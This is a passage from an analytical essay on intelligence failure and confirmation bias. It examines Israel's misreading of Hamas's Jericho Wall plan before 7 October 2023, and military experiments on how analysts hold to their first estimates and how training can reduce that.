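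Hindsight makes all these judgements harsher. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had heard none. Someone who knows what happened on 6 October will likewise find the signs of war more obvious than they were at the time.

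Hindsight also affects who gets remembered. Histories include Siman-Tov because he was right, but few people would now look for an officer who had written the same papers in 1971, when they would have been wrong.

The fairest evidence against Zeira is therefore what he and his colleagues thought before the attack. On the morning of 5 October they knew that the Soviet families were leaving, and they looked for an innocent reason but could not find one. They could see that something was wrong with the estimate without knowing the outcome.

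## The Israeli estimates before 7 October 2023

At 6.29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Egyptian and Syrian attack, Hamas invaded southern Israel from the Gaza Strip. The Palestinian Islamist movement had ruled Gaza since 2007. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports the Israeli military's figures of about 5,500 attackers, 114 breaches in the border fence, 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. The division guarding the border had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday.

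Much of the evidence about the failure comes from the military's investigations of itself. It published the main ones in February 2025. A panel of former senior officers then reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and judged only ten fully sound, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

### A deterred enemy behind a fence

Israel estimated that Hamas did not want a large war and could not mount an invasion if it did. Officers thought Hamas's losses in four earlier rounds of fighting, most recently in May 2021, had deterred it. They expected better living conditions in Gaza to make the Hamas leader there, Yahya Sinwar, still less willing to fight. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* describes the accompanying policy, which was to "manage the conflict" and restore calm after each short round.

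The military saw rockets as the main danger from Gaza and expected any ground attack to be a raid. Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza front, planned for a surprise attack, but its most extreme scenario had several dozen men crossing at six to eight points, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. In 2021 Israel had completed a billion-dollar barrier with sensors above ground and an underground wall to stop tunnels. Its purpose was to control riots and delay small groups of infiltrators, but the military trusted it enough to reduce the number of troops behind it.

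Evidence supported this view. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023, and Hamas stayed out both times. Hamas also negotiated for permits that let Gazans work in Israel. But some of the supporting evidence was wrong. The military believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels in 2021, which it thought was most of the network. According to The Jerusalem Post, it had destroyed 25 kilometres out of 500.

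Officers could also fall back on one part of the estimate when evidence cast doubt on the other. An officer who saw Hamas practising an invasion could dismiss it as ambition because he believed Hamas did not want a war. If he began to doubt that, he could still believe that Hamas was only capable of a raid.

### The captured plan

Israel had collected versions of Hamas's attack plans for years. In 2018 it obtained an outline of a plan it code-named "Jericho Wall", and in 2022 a detailed version of about 40 pages. (Accounts of the month range from March to August.) New York Times reporters read a translation (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Staff of The New York Times*). Under the plan, rockets would drive Israeli soldiers into their bunkers while drones knocked out the cameras and automated machine guns along the fence. Gunmen would then break through at 60 points and overrun military bases, including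 the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border.

The division's analysts described the plan as a raid "unprecedented in its scope". But they called it a "compass", meaning that it set a goal Hamas had not yet reached. Most senior officers who discussed it agreed that it was a guide to building up forces. They pointed out that all armies write plans they never use, and they thought Hamas could send a few dozen men across the border, not hundreds.

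That was a defensible first reaction, since a plan shows what its author would like to do but is little evidence that he can do it. The other side can also use the plan to work out which preparations to look for. To carry out Jericho Wall, Hamas would need attack drones, teams trained to breach the fence and extensive rehearsal. In the year before the war, it improved its ability to hit observation posts with rockets and explosive drones, and strengthened the engineering units that could breach the barrier.

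Nobody tracked these changes against the plan. All Israel News reports that the panel of former officers, led by retired Major General Sami Turgeman, found that nobody continuously monitored the plan between its discovery and the attack. The military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and, with no new intelligence, took no further measures. That November, a Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid". Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of the plan after the war began, although he had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command.

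Because of poor record-keeping, some of the officers who read the detailed version did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan in 2018. A plan that Hamas had been developing for four years deserved more attention than one it had just written, but even an unbiased officer would have missed this if nobody had told him about the earlier version.

### Warnings from below

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, did compare the plan with what Hamas was doing. Most accounts call her V. On 6 July 2023 she wrote to other intelligence specialists about a day-long exercise in which dozens of Hamas commandos had practised shooting down aircraft and capturing a kibbutz and a military training base while senior Hamas commanders watched. The fighters used the same verse from the Quran that appears at the top of Jericho Wall. V. argued that the exercise matched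 the plan and that Hamas was becoming able to carry it out.

The Gaza Division's intelligence officer praised V.'s analysis but called the scenario imaginary and proposed to wait patiently. *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (The Jerusalem Post, October 2026) identifies him as Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror. Some of V.'s colleagues took her side, and she wrote again in the autumn. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes her email as saying, "It is no longer a plan only on paper." Amidror thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after the holiday of Sukkot, which ended the day before the attack.

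Soldiers who watched the border through cameras also reported suspicious activity for months, but their superiors largely ignored them, as Lawfare recounts. About three weeks before the attack, the Gaza Division itself warned in a document that Hamas was preparing to take at least 200 captives, according to JNS's *IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity*.

The Jerusalem Post gives several reasons why V.'s warnings carried so little weight. She was junior, she had done the research on her own initiative, and her unit's job was to collect intelligence, not to interpret it. She had also been warning of an invasion since 2022 without giving a date, and no invasion had come. In April 2023 military intelligence had raised an alarm about Gaza, and when nothing happened, officers decided that the alarm had wasted resources.

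Her rank was a poor reason to dismiss the exercise, because it had no bearing on whether the exercise matched the plan. Amidror's claim that the scenario was imaginary was also a poor reason, because the exercise was evidence against that claim. The record of false alarms was a better reason, but the record was wrong. Israel learned from documents and prisoners captured during the war that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023.

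Laplace's rule, which gave a rough chance of war in 1973, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an officer remembers four alarms about Gaza and believes all were baseless. The rule gives a one in six chance that the next alarm reflects real preparations to invade. If he learns that three of the four reflected real preparations that Hamas abandoned, the chance rises to four in six. The number of alarms here is invented. But any army that counts only attacks that take place will record its near misses as false alarms. Amidror could not have known about those near misses, so his reliance on the record was more reasonable than it now looks.

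### The night of 6 October

At about 9 p.m. on 6 October, Southern Command and the Gaza Division learned that Hamas fighters were activating Israeli SIM cards. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, had planted the cards in Gaza to warn of moves by Hamas's commando force, the Nukhba. Five warning signs arrived that evening and night, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket units, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

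Intelligence officers found an innocent explanation for each sign. They thought Hamas might be holding an exercise, or bracing for an Israeli strike after leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before suggested that Israel was considering killing its leaders. Fighters had switched on the cards before, and each time they had been training, although Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that this time there were far more cards over a wider area. By contrast, the Shin Bet found that its agents were reassured because fighters had activated a similar number of cards at the same time a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025).

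October 2022, a year earlier, was one of the months in which Hamas nearly invaded. If the two events were connected, the agents were reassured by the preparations for an attack that Hamas had called off.

Halevi took seriously the possibility that Hamas was planning an attack. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs his night from interviews with officers. An aide phoned him at 3.20 a.m. to say that all the intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in its normal routine. Halevi wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a sheet of paper and tried to work out what Hamas might be planning. He listed a landing on Zikim beach and an infiltration through a tunnel in the south, but not a mass invasion.

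Halevi had deliberately looked for a threat, but found only ones small enough to fit the military's picture of Hamas. Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, told him in a call at 3.30 that everyone thought an attack in the next few hours very unlikely. Halevi still asked for another drone, and for troops at the beach and the tunnel. No troops went to the tunnel, and Finkelman found that a squad already reinforced the beach every morning. The Gaza Division's commander, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, expected at most a bomb on the fence or an anti-tank missile. He told his brigades to keep away from the fence that morning, a sensible precaution against a bomb that did not help against an invasion.

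Commanders also feared that a visible alert would show Hamas that Israel was tracking the cards, which had taken years to put in place. A senior air force officer was told that there were warning signs but that he should do nothing conspicuous. He went back to sleep and woke to the sirens. Zeira had kept his best listening devices switched off in 1973 to protect them, whereas in 2023 the source was working but commanders limited how they responded to its information.

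The rule for mobilising in 1973 applies here too. If the chance of an attack was 1%, raising the alert was worth it as long as a surprise attack would do more than a hundred times as much harm as losing the source. An invasion might do that much harm, but a bomb on the fence would not. The military's view of Hamas therefore led commanders to underestimate both the chance of an attack and the harm it could do. The investigators thought this trade-off was unnecessary, because commanders could have prepared the troops better without exposing the source.

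Poor organisation made things worse. Many officers saw only some of the signs, and nobody briefed the commander of the air force. The investigators believed that one person who had seen all the signs would probably have issued an alert.

### What Hamas had learned about Israel

Raad Saad, Hamas's head of operations, developed its attack plan, Jericho Wall, in response to Israel's construction of the underground wall, according to Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. The wall had made tunnelling harder, so Hamas planned to cross above ground. The plan began with destroying the border sensors, which had helped Israeli troops easily stop some small crossings by Hamas in May 2021.

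On 7 October drones hit the surveillance and communications towers along the border, and explosives and tractors opened gaps in the fence. At several bases the gunmen knew where the communications servers were and destroyed them. Other squads waited at road junctions to ambush reinforcements. Israel had put sensors where it once had soldiers, so when the sensors failed, its commanders could not see where the attackers were. The troops on the border struggled to call for help.

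Hamas also took advantage of what Israelis expected of it. During the summer it organised Friday riots at the fence, and the military later concluded that these had served as cover for placing explosives. On Friday 6 October there were no riots. This could have meant either calm or that Hamas was preparing to attack, and officers took it for calm. Some had brought their children to spend the holiday on base. Hamas told very few people the date of the attack. Even some of its senior commanders learned it only hours before, much as Egyptian officers had in 1973.

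Hamas's decision to stay out of the fighting in 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret. The military's investigators treat it as part of a long deception, and Hamas lost prestige among its own fighters because of it. But the Jerusalem Post notes that Hamas also stayed out of fighting in 2019 and then went to war in May 2021, which would have been odd during a campaign to look peaceful. Perhaps Hamas only wanted to preserve its forces, and falsely reassuring Israel was an unplanned benefit. Israeli analysts would have faced the same misleading evidence either way.

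### The devil's advocate office

Israel had a body, called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for, roughly, "on the contrary"), whose job was to challenge estimates like this one. Military intelligence created it after the 1973 war, on the Agranat Commission's recommendation, to give ministers the second opinion they had lacked.

In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the branch's research division, described how it worked. Experienced officers criticised the analysts' papers and wrote others arguing the opposite case. They also considered possible drastic changes for the worse that nobody expected. Their papers went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers, so the analysts they criticised could not block them.

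The office had weakened by 2023. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports that the office had fewer officers than before and a lower-ranking commander, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* says it had a handful of staff.

The head of the IDF Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent papers to military and government decision makers on the 21st and 26th, and made the same case at two intelligence meetings on the 26th and 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery, both of which were bad for Hamas.

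His warning was good, but it was easy to fit into the existing estimate. He predicted a confrontation, which officers who expected rockets from Gaza could take to mean another few days of rocket fire. He also challenged only half of the estimate, by arguing that Hamas wanted to fight. V. had argued that Hamas was learning how to invade, but she had not disputed the common view that Sinwar did not want a war.

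Suppose a general sees a 5% chance that Hamas wants a big war and, separately, a 5% chance that it could mount an invasion. Multiplying the two, he puts the chance of an invasion at 0.25%. If V. persuades him to raise the second figure to 80%, his estimate rises only to 4%. If instead the devil's advocate persuades him to raise the first to 50%, it rises only to 2.5%. If both persuade him, it rises to 40%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two strong warnings can each leave an estimate low when nobody combines them.

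In the weeks before the attack, Southern Command also set up "red teams", groups assigned to question its assumptions, including the belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September and, unlike the generals' other appointed critics, largely agreed with the prevailing view.

### Appointed and sincere dissent

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two studies comparing people who were told to disagree with people who really did. Sincere dissenters prompted others to think of more and better ideas than devil's advocates did, even when the others knew that the advocate believed what he was arguing. In one of the studies, role-played dissent led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

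Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested the effect of dissent on confirmation bias in 2002, with 201 managers and employees in groups of three. The groups could choose further information to read before making a decision. Groups whose members all agreed at the start tended to pick material that supported their view. A devil's advocate reduced this bias less than a member who really preferred another option did, partly because real disagreement made the groups less sure of themselves.

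An appointed devil's advocate is still better than none. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone.

These results suggest one reason the September papers had so little effect. Readers knew that the office existed to disagree, so the claim in its papers that Hamas wanted to fight was little evidence that anyone believed it.

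V.'s dissent was sincere, but it also failed. In the experiments, the dissenter spoke to a few equals who had to discuss the matter, whereas V. emailed a lieutenant colonel who decided how much to pass up the chain of command. According to the Jerusalem Post, he either withheld her September warning from the head of military intelligence or passed it on in vague terms on 3 October. An intelligence service that wants to benefit from sincere dissent needs a way to get it to the people who can move troops.

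Brigadier General Moshe Schneid is to expand the military's devil's advocate office to the size of a brigade and review almost all the work of the analysts and Unit 8200. The investigators put more weight on recruiting people with broader academic training and keeping experts on the same subject for longer, which might have helped someone connect the plans of 2018 and 2022.

### Policy, spies and soldiers

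Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to the prime minister's mistaken assumptions. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) similarly argues that leaders' political priorities determine whether they question or ignore the warnings they receive. Benjamin Netanyahu's government wanted quiet in Gaza, and between 2021 and 2023 Israel avoided striking Hamas while fighting Islamic Jihad. An analyst who said that Hamas was preparing for war therefore also implied that this policy had failed.

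Policy explains well why Israel did not attack Hamas first, but not why so few soldiers guarded the border, since a government that wants quiet can still post more soldiers behind its own fence. The military's investigators also blamed military intelligence for failing to show ministers that their approach was wrong.

The record is weakest on what ministers knew. Retired Major General Roni Numa has led a separate review of how the military handled Jericho Wall, but his mandate did not cover politicians. Netanyahu refused to set up a state commission of inquiry, the kind that Agranat led, saying it would be biased. In July 2026 parliament advanced a bill for a commission appointed by politicians, according to AFP's *Israeli opposition slams bill proposing politically appointed Oct 7 commission* (2026). That October an independent commission was still only a party's election proposal, according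 to i24NEWS's *Amcha Yisrael unveils framework for independent October 7 commission of inquiry* (2026).

Israel also had few spies in Gaza. In 2012 the government left human intelligence there to the Shin Bet alone. Ilnai's sources say that by 2023 the agency could barely penetrate Hamas. Other sources told the Jerusalem Post that the agency still had many informants and could not explain their silence. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa blames reliance on technology for the intelligence failure that night.

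Israel's technical surveillance also had gaps. Unit 8200 monitored Hamas's leaders but not its ordinary fighters, and had stopped listening to the fighters' handheld radios a year before the attack. The camera on the only drone routinely flying over Gaza was not switched on until 4 a.m. on the night of the attack, according to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*. These gaps were partly bad luck and partly a result of the estimate. Listening to the leaders made sense if the danger was rockets fired on their orders, but it meant that Israel was not listening to the thousands of fighters preparing to cross the border, who were the most likely to reveal the attack.

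Pattern fixation therefore explains the estimates of the previous year better than those of the last night. The signs that night were ambiguous, and officers had only hours to interpret them. They had more than a year to test the Jericho Wall plan against Hamas's training and weapons, and most of them kept calling it a raid. An alert at midnight would have saved lives but still left 671 soldiers facing about eight times as many attackers.

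An inquiry into the Paga outpost, where 18 troops died, found that the soldiers there had never practised defending it against a large assault (Ben Kimon, *IDF probe*, 2026).

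## Army experiments on analysts who kept their first estimate

An experimenter can give the same reports to analysts who have reached different estimates of the enemy and record how each interprets them. This can come close to showing how Lieutenant Colonel Amidror would have read V.'s emails in the summer of 2023 if he had already been expecting an invasion.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, ran such an experiment with US Army intelligence analysts. Few researchers have done the same. The National Research Council's *Cognitive Biases* (2015) still relied on analyses of large disasters and the general research literature to argue that biases matter to the military.

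### The same reports for opposite estimates

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) describe a procedure in which analysts worked in pairs. Each pair read a battlefield scenario, chose which of three avenues of approach the enemy was most likely to use for its attack, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An avenue of approach is a route that an attacking force can use to reach its objective.

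The pair then received three rounds of fifteen reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely avenues, three supported the other and nine were neutral. After each round, the pair gave a new estimate and confidence figure. At the end, they scored all 45 reports from −2 to +2 by how strongly each contradicted or supported the avenue the pair now thought most likely.

Over the whole experiment, nine reports favoured each of the two leading avenues and 27 favoured neither. If the reports favouring one avenue were about as strong as those favouring the other, a pair had no more reason to prefer its avenue at the end than at the start.

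The pairs disagreed about where the attack would come. Whichever avenue they had chosen, their confidence was generally high and tended to rise as reports came in. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often scored contradicting reports as neutral and sometimes attributed them to deliberate deception.

A made-up example shows how this can push an estimate up. Suppose there are nine supporting reports, which should score +1 each, and nine contradicting reports, which should score −1 each, so the correct total is zero. A pair scores all nine supporting reports and five of the contradicting ones correctly, but calls three of the others neutral and one a trick. The trick counts as +1, because an enemy who fakes activity in the south presumably means to attack in the north. The total is 9 − 5 + 1, or +5. A pair that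 favours the other avenue can treat the same reports in the same way and reach +5 for the opposite conclusion.

### Why the rise in confidence is the stronger evidence

The uneven weights are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because an analyst can have good reason to trust a report less when it contradicts his estimate. Suppose Blue is 80% sure of a northern attack. Half of its sources are always right, and the other half guess at random between north and south. If a source reports a southern attack, there is a 71% chance that it is one of the guessers. If it reports a northern attack, the chance is only 38%. Blue should therefore trust a source less solely because it reported a southern attack. An analyst who reasoned this way would rate sources much as Tolcott's analysts did.

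He should not become more confident, though. If one report of each kind arrives from separate sources, they cancel out, because the chance of getting one correct and one incorrect report is the same whether the attack is coming in the north or in the south. Blue should stay at 80%, whether he gets one report of each kind or nine.

In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards showed that people tend to revise their judgements less than Bayes' rule requires. This slowness to revise would have kept the analysts' confidence about where it started, so it does not explain the rise either.

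The experiment can also show that analysts misread the evidence without the experimenters having to decide where the enemy was going. If the reports had favoured a northern attack, the pairs who expected one would have been right to grow more confident, but those who expected a southern attack should have grown less confident. When confidence tends to rise in both groups, some pairs are misreading the reports. Historical cases are hard to judge because they lack this comparison. In 1973, for example, there was no second Israeli staff that began the week expecting war and read the same reports.

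Both camps could justifiably become a little more confident only if a report that supported either of the leading avenues also made the third less likely. If a pair initially gave its first choice a 60% chance, its second 30% and the third 10%, ruling out the third altogether would raise its first choice to 67%. That could justify a small rise in confidence, but not a large one.

The analysts gave the scores only after the last round, when each pair had already committed itself to an estimate four times. Some of the low scores may therefore have been justifications that the analysts thought of afterwards, rather than their reasons for keeping their estimates. The 27 neutral reports may also have raised confidence by their number alone, if the analysts felt that they knew the battlefield better with every message. That would be a different error from discounting contrary evidence.

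The reports were balanced so that no one avenue was the right answer, which means the experiment cannot show how often keeping a first estimate leads to a wrong one. Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007), in *Overcoming Decision Making Bias*, argue that people have stretched laboratory findings too far in explaining intelligence failures. In the classic studies, participants did small, quick tasks, seldom had to defend a conclusion, and faced no penalty for mistakes. Tolcott's experiment meets part of this objection because his analysts were trained and had to combine dozens of reports, although they would not lose a battle if they were wrong.

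Tolcott later described the result more strongly. In a paper for a 1991 conference in Stockholm, which Collyer (1992) published in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, he wrote of an "overwhelming tendency" to regard new information as confirming. According to the 1989 paper, the analysts usually recognised contrary evidence as contrary but gave it less weight. A later experiment supports this milder description.

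### A replication about an exploding gun

Cheikes and his colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation MITRE, tested whether Tolcott's result would hold for a different kind of problem. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, typically for nine or ten years.

The participants considered what caused the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*, a question investigators never settled. They had three possible explanations: that a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, that static electricity set off the powder, or that the gun captain hid a small incendiary device among the bags. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

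The experimenters had scored every item of evidence beforehand and ordered the items so that the early ones would mislead. Adding up these scores shows how the support for each explanation changed.

| Net support after | Ramming | Static electricity | Hidden device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Round 2 | 7.75 | 5.00 | 8.25 |
| Round 3 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| Round 4 | 7.25 | 9.00 | 7.75 |

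Static electricity initially ranked well behind but ended up first. The ranking depends on the experimenters' opinion of each item, although they threw out any item if they disagreed about which way it pointed.

Cheikes and colleagues found that people gave more weight to evidence for their current belief than to evidence against it. But their belief did not affect which explanation they thought the evidence supported. Someone who suspected the gun captain would still accept that a piece of evidence pointed away from him, but would think it less important than others did.

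Analysts will truthfully say they have noticed the evidence against their estimate, so a supervisor would learn more by asking how much weight they give each item and why. Half of the participants also used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a scoring method that intelligence agencies recommend to counter this bias. The results were mixed.

### The order in which evidence arrives

If an early estimate affects how people read later reports, people who see the same reports in a different order should reach different conclusions. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference as long as each report means the same thing wherever it appears in the sequence, because multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order.

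Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested this with officers who operated the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The officers sat at the Army's Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, and decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Under certain conditions, the order in which they received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and what action they took against it.

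Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, found that officers kept their first impression when they could explain away the latest item of information, and otherwise based their judgment on that item. The pattern appeared among experienced officers working alone and in two-person teams.

Suppose an aircraft flies along a corridor reserved for friendly traffic and then leaves it. An officer who has already judged it friendly might assume that the pilot is lost or has battle damage. If the aircraft instead appears outside the corridor and then enters it, an officer who has judged it hostile might assume that the pilot has discovered where the corridor is. The order can matter in real life, because leaving a corridor is a different action from entering one. A verdict that changes with the order is therefore not always evidence of an error.

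Adelman's result also helps to explain Tolcott's. An officer watching for a ground attack can explain away almost any single report, because enemies feint, patrols make mistakes and units move for routine reasons. That would make the first estimate likely to survive. The Soviet evacuation of October 1973 was unexplained, so by the same reasoning it should have changed the Israeli estimate, but it did not.

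### Briefings, displays and a choice of questions

Tolcott and his co-workers then looked for ways to reduce the bias, and he summarised the results in Stockholm without giving figures. A brief talk about biases in judgement helped, as did displays that clearly showed how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. An ordinary situation map puts a unit symbol at a definite spot, whether a patrol saw the unit an hour ago or somebody inferred its position from a template, so showing the uncertainty might make analysts more willing to revise an estimate.

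The analysts also paid more attention to disconfirming evidence when they could choose which items to receive than when the reports arrived unrequested. Yet *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005), from the same programme, reports that analysts who had a choice consistently asked for information that would support their hypothesis rather than information that would best settle the question. The two results are compatible if people ask questions hoping for confirmation but take contrary answers more seriously when they chose the question. A commander could use this by making his intelligence officer write down what he expects a drone to find before sending it.

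The Army also tried an experimental computer aid called BAUDI, which applied Bayes' rule for the analyst. The analyst entered his starting probability for each hypothesis and, as each report came in, the chance of receiving it if each hypothesis were true. Analysts who used the aid came closer to the Bayesian answer than those who did not, and were better at telling how likely the different hypotheses were.

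The aid would have done little for an analyst who entered biased figures. The officer at the river who gave a ratio of 0.9 to every report that conflicted with his estimate would have had his 72% confirmed by the computer. Tolcott also pointed out that the model behind such a calculation may no longer be right once the enemy introduces new units or tactics.

### The Singapore experiment

In October 2004 Major Chien Wei Chia of the Singapore Armed Forces tested displays for a whole command team over four days with 96 graduates of Singapore's command and staff course. He tried out ideas with 48 of them on the first two days. On the last two, he ran the formal experiment with the other 48, most of them majors, in teams of four.

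Each officer played a battalion commander in an armoured brigade whose commander had just died in action. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the story encouraged the officers to think that these were the only ones and that Blue outnumbered the enemy. Before choosing whether to commit the brigade or pull back, the team had one drone flight left, which could photograph ten squares. Each officer first picked ten squares alone, and the team then discussed the plans and agreed on one.

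Chia scored each plan on a scale from −10 to +10. An officer who used every photograph on the tanks already on the map scored +10, and one who used them all to look for tanks elsewhere scored −10. The 144 individual plans averaged 3.78, and more than 40 scored at or near +10. He counted any score above zero as confirmation bias, and concluded that the bias existed among Singapore's commanders.

That conclusion depends on where Chia put the zero on his scale. An officer scored zero by dividing the photographs equally between known tanks and possible ones, and there is no obvious reason to treat that split as ideal. A commander may badly need to know whether the tanks he has found are still there. When Chia judged his displays, he assumed that using 70% of the photographs on known tanks and 30% on the rest would be adequate. That split scores +4 on his scale, so by this standard the average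 officer's split was almost exactly right.

The officers at the top of the scale are better evidence, because someone who photographed only the known tanks could not have discovered that the story was wrong, whatever the drone found.

The officers also devoted more of the flight to the enemy tanks when the tanks were near (about 80%) than when they were far away (about 60%). Chia used distance as a stand-in for stress and concluded that stress makes the bias worse. But nearby tanks can also attack sooner, so even a calm officer might watch them more closely.

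On the first trial day, discussions kept returning to the same points and strong personalities swayed the result, so one of the officers suggested a display showing where the team members' plans differed. On the second day, the teams with this display talked about little except the differences, and often ignored the reasons behind the squares that everyone had picked. This is a serious drawback in a tool meant to reduce confirmation bias, because a mistake that all four officers share will not show up as a difference. Chia therefore added a second display, which combined the four plans into one picture without marking who disagreed.

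In the formal runs, he compared each team's final score with the midpoint between its highest and lowest individual scores. Teams without a display finished close to the midpoint. Teams with the combined picture moved towards searching for hidden tanks, whether the known tanks were near or far. Teams that saw how their members differed searched more for hidden tanks when the known tanks were near and less when the known tanks were far.

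Chia judged these effects against a threshold of p < 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. If the displays had no effect, about one experiment in four would still meet this threshold. He was open about this and offered the result as a reason for further work, which is about all it can support.

### Teaching officers what to do with conflicting evidence

Freeman Marvin, one of the three researchers behind the 1989 experiment, later helped test a training course designed mainly by Marvin Cohen. Cohen had argued that explaining away conflicting reports is often rational. The course reflected that view and aimed to make officers notice the assumptions they needed to explain a report away.

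Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, open with an example in which an American division is defending a port. The enemy commander to the north is skilled and well equipped to cross rivers, but his roads are poor. The commander to the south is less able, but he has good roads and has been advancing. The American commander expects the main attack from the south because the enemy follows Soviet doctrine, which is to exploit success. Then some of the southern commander's troops move north, his forces destroy a bridge in the path of their own advance, and their radios fall silent.

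The course took 90 minutes. In the first part, each officer recalled a time when he had been completely sure of an assessment, and the instructor used Cohen's crystal ball technique to make him explain how it could have been wrong. In the second part, the officers recalled times when events had surprised them. They learned to deal with a conflicting report, rather than set it aside, by either reinterpreting it to fit their assessment or building a new assessment that accounted for all the reports, including the earlier ones.

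At the port, an officer who still expected a southern attack would have to spell out what he now believed, perhaps that the troops moving north were a feint, that the enemy had another way over the river and that the radio silence was meant to hide preparations for the attack. He could then compare how likely all of that was with the simpler explanation that the main attack had shifted north.

Cohen and his colleagues tested the course with a scenario about the invasion of an island. Officers read someone else's assessment of the situation, rated how much they agreed with it and wrote down their reasons. They then read an update, rated the assessment again and explained the new rating. They did problems like this before and after the training, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of military experts. The abstract lists 43 participants, but the summary accounts for only 37,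 of whom 29 took the course and eight were controls.

The training mainly led officers to write fewer statements that counted neither for nor against the assessment, which apparently made their arguments more accurate. They did not produce significantly more arguments than the controls, and the overall quality of their arguments was not significantly higher.

Some of the untrained officers' behaviour was the reverse of what Tolcott had found. On three of the problems, officers who agreed with the assessment at first tended to read the new information as evidence against it, and abandoned the assessment too easily. On other problems they kept it too long. The training appeared to reduce both errors, on two problems each. This counts in its favour, because a course that only warned officers against stubbornness would have made the first error worse.

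Cohen's result may differ from Tolcott's because Cohen's officers were judging an estimate someone had given them, while Tolcott's analysts had worked out their own and stated it several times. People may find it easier to abandon someone else's estimate. If so, an army could benefit from having a different officer review an estimate when the evidence changes.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs that teaching officers to doubt themselves made them hesitate or change their minds with every message, and found neither effect. Commanders might reasonably worry about both. On one problem, the trained officers were less confident than the controls before the update and significantly more confident after it, as one would hope if they had thought about the weak points in advance.

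But with 29 trained officers and just eight controls, a statistical test will reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which would be a huge effect for a 90-minute course. The trial makes it unlikely that the training greatly reduced officers' confidence, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

The Army liked the course and adapted its techniques for an experimental class at its staff college, where students felt that their expertise had risen by 20%. It then included the techniques in a new compulsory course on critical thinking. The students' own estimate is weak evidence, because overconfidence would also make them feel more expert.

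### Does such training last and carry over?

Tolcott doubted the value of training people in general reasoning skills. He told the Stockholm meeting that most research suggested such skills did not transfer to a wide variety of situations, though he thought they might carry across different tactical problems. He still saw some evidence that experience and training can improve decisions, citing the studies of intelligence analysts and weather forecasters. When forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained very close to 70% of the time. Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but an analyst who estimates an enemy's intentions may wait years, or never find out because the enemy changed his plans.

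Computer games can supply some of the missing feedback. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for games that trained people to recognise and avoid their own biases. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments with such games in *Debiasing Decisions*. Each participant either played a game or watched an instructional video in a single session. Players made judgements while solving a mystery, then learned how biased those judgements had been and practised making better ones. One experiment covered confirmation bias, people's blindness to their own biases, and their tendency to attribute behaviour to character when circumstances caused it.

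The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% both times. Cohen's trial produced no comparable evidence that the effect lasted. But Cohen tested officers on battlefield problems, while Morewedge's participants answered questions designed to measure the biases they had just studied.

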